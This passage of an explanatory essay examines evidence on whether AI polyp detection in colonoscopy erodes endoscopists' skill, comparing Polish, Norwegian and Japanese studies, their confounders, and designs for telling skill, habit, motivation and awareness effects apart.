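The measured benefit of AI depends on the baseline. Once AI was in use, detection was three points higher on days with it than on days without it (with a rough interval of −1.5 to 7.5), but still three points lower than before anyone used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their control groups could have included doctors whose detection had already worsened from using it.

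### Workload, patients and chance

The switching by date divides only the examinations done after AI was introduced. The main result is an ordinary before-and-after comparison with the earlier period, so the switching cannot rule out the effects of other things that changed at the same time.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who are tired or hurried by the extra work may find fewer growths. The real increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from the waiting list.

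Those people may have differed from the earlier patients. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age group and sex hardly changed the estimate, so these two factors do not explain the fall. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients, and no adjustment can separate the effect of AI from the effect of workload, which rose in the same months. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible cause.

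The fall was also very uneven. Among the five female endoscopists, detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. Among the 14 men, it dropped by only 2.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval (−8.0 to 2.3) includes no change. Sex may well be incidental, because the women started with much higher rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also declined most, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the same effect. The main confidence interval is calculated as if the 1,443 examinations were independent, but only 19 people could have lost skill, so the real uncertainty is larger.

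In their published reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers called it hypothesis-generating, which seems right. The data justify a better study, but they are weak grounds for telling clinics that AI erodes their doctors' ability.

### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced endoscopists, this was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 with it and 27.2 after its removal. For the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 afterwards, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

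This result contradicts the Polish one less than it seems to. For the experienced group, the interval for the odds ratio after AI runs from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3 per cent, a ratio of 0.76 gives about 23.1 per cent, so the data are compatible with a fall of up to about five points. The Polish interval starts at a fall of 1.6 points, so the two overlap considerably. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

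Pedersen and colleagues also emphasize that they tested doctors after the AI was permanently removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A decline might therefore disappear once people stop using AI.

That can't fully reconcile the findings, because a Japanese study also tested doctors while they were still using AI on other patients. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. However, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss of skill. The team also included developers of the AI system, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study.

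### No interrupted picture to rebuild

An endoscopist working without AI for the day knows before she starts that the system is off, and she inspects every part of the bowel herself from the beginning. She therefore has nothing to catch up on, unlike a driver who takes over from an automated car at motorway speed and has not been watching the traffic. The closest parallel to her situation is the last block of the space-capsule experiment, when people worked manually after a break and diagnosed faults as well as before.

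In the situation-awareness explanation, automation weakens people's grasp of a task while it is helping them with that task. It gives no help on days when the AI is off, so if AI caused the Polish decline, the doctors must have carried something over from the days when they used it.

Lost skill is one possible explanation, and airline pilots' navigation skills seem to fade when a computer navigates for them for years. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose much skill in three months, and suggests that they had changed their habits instead. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose "skill reallocation". In their account, doctors who rely on AI to spot growths get less practice at spotting them and attend more to other parts of the job, such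 as exposing the whole bowel wall.

There is some evidence that doctors search differently when they use AI. Troya and colleagues (2022) found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less when AI was on, and Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another of the published letters, interpret this as endoscopists waiting for the system's marks. But a habit formed while using AI explains the Polish result only if it persists when the doctors work without AI, and nobody tracked the Polish doctors' eyes.

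Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible. Reduced effort might show in how long doctors inspect the bowel while withdrawing the camera, but the Polish data do not include this time. In the Norwegian study, both groups took longer with AI on, which would be unexpected if doctors were leaving the work to the AI, though they may have spent the extra time checking its marks.

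### Telling skill, habit, motivation and awareness apart

These explanations predict different kinds of misses and different remedies:

| What AI has changed | What a study should find | What should restore detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Doctors look straight at a growth and take it for normal tissue | Practice without AI, gradually |
| Habits of search | Doctors' eyes cover less of the screen | Instruction to search systematically, fairly quickly |
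| Motivation | Doctors inspect the bowel more hastily | Feedback or another reason to try harder |
| Awareness | Doctors do worse when AI stops midway, but not when it is off from the start | A second look at the part they were inspecting |

Researchers would have to randomly assign endoscopists, rather than days, to use AI or continue without it during the same months, so that a rise in workload or a change in patients would affect both groups. They would need about 820 examinations per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent if every examination were independent. Because each doctor performs many examinations, they would need more.

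They would also need eye-tracking, inspection times and full video recordings from AI-off days. Independent reviewers could then search the recordings for growths that were visible on the screen. A growth that the doctor looked at but passed over suggests a loss of skill or concentration, while one she never looked at suggests poor search. Paying some doctors for each confirmed adenoma would help identify a lack of effort.

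To test whether lost awareness is the cause, the AI has to stop during an examination, which researchers could arrange safely with recordings. For some doctors the AI would be off from the start, and for others it would stop halfway through without notice. Shortly afterwards, the researchers could freeze some of the recordings and ask which parts of the bowel wall had been in view and whether the AI was still working. Lost awareness would be a good explanation if only the doctors whose AI stopped halfway missed more growths than doctors who had never used AI, and those who answered badly missed the most. If both groups did equally worse than doctors who had never used AI, the cause would have to be something that was present before the examination began.
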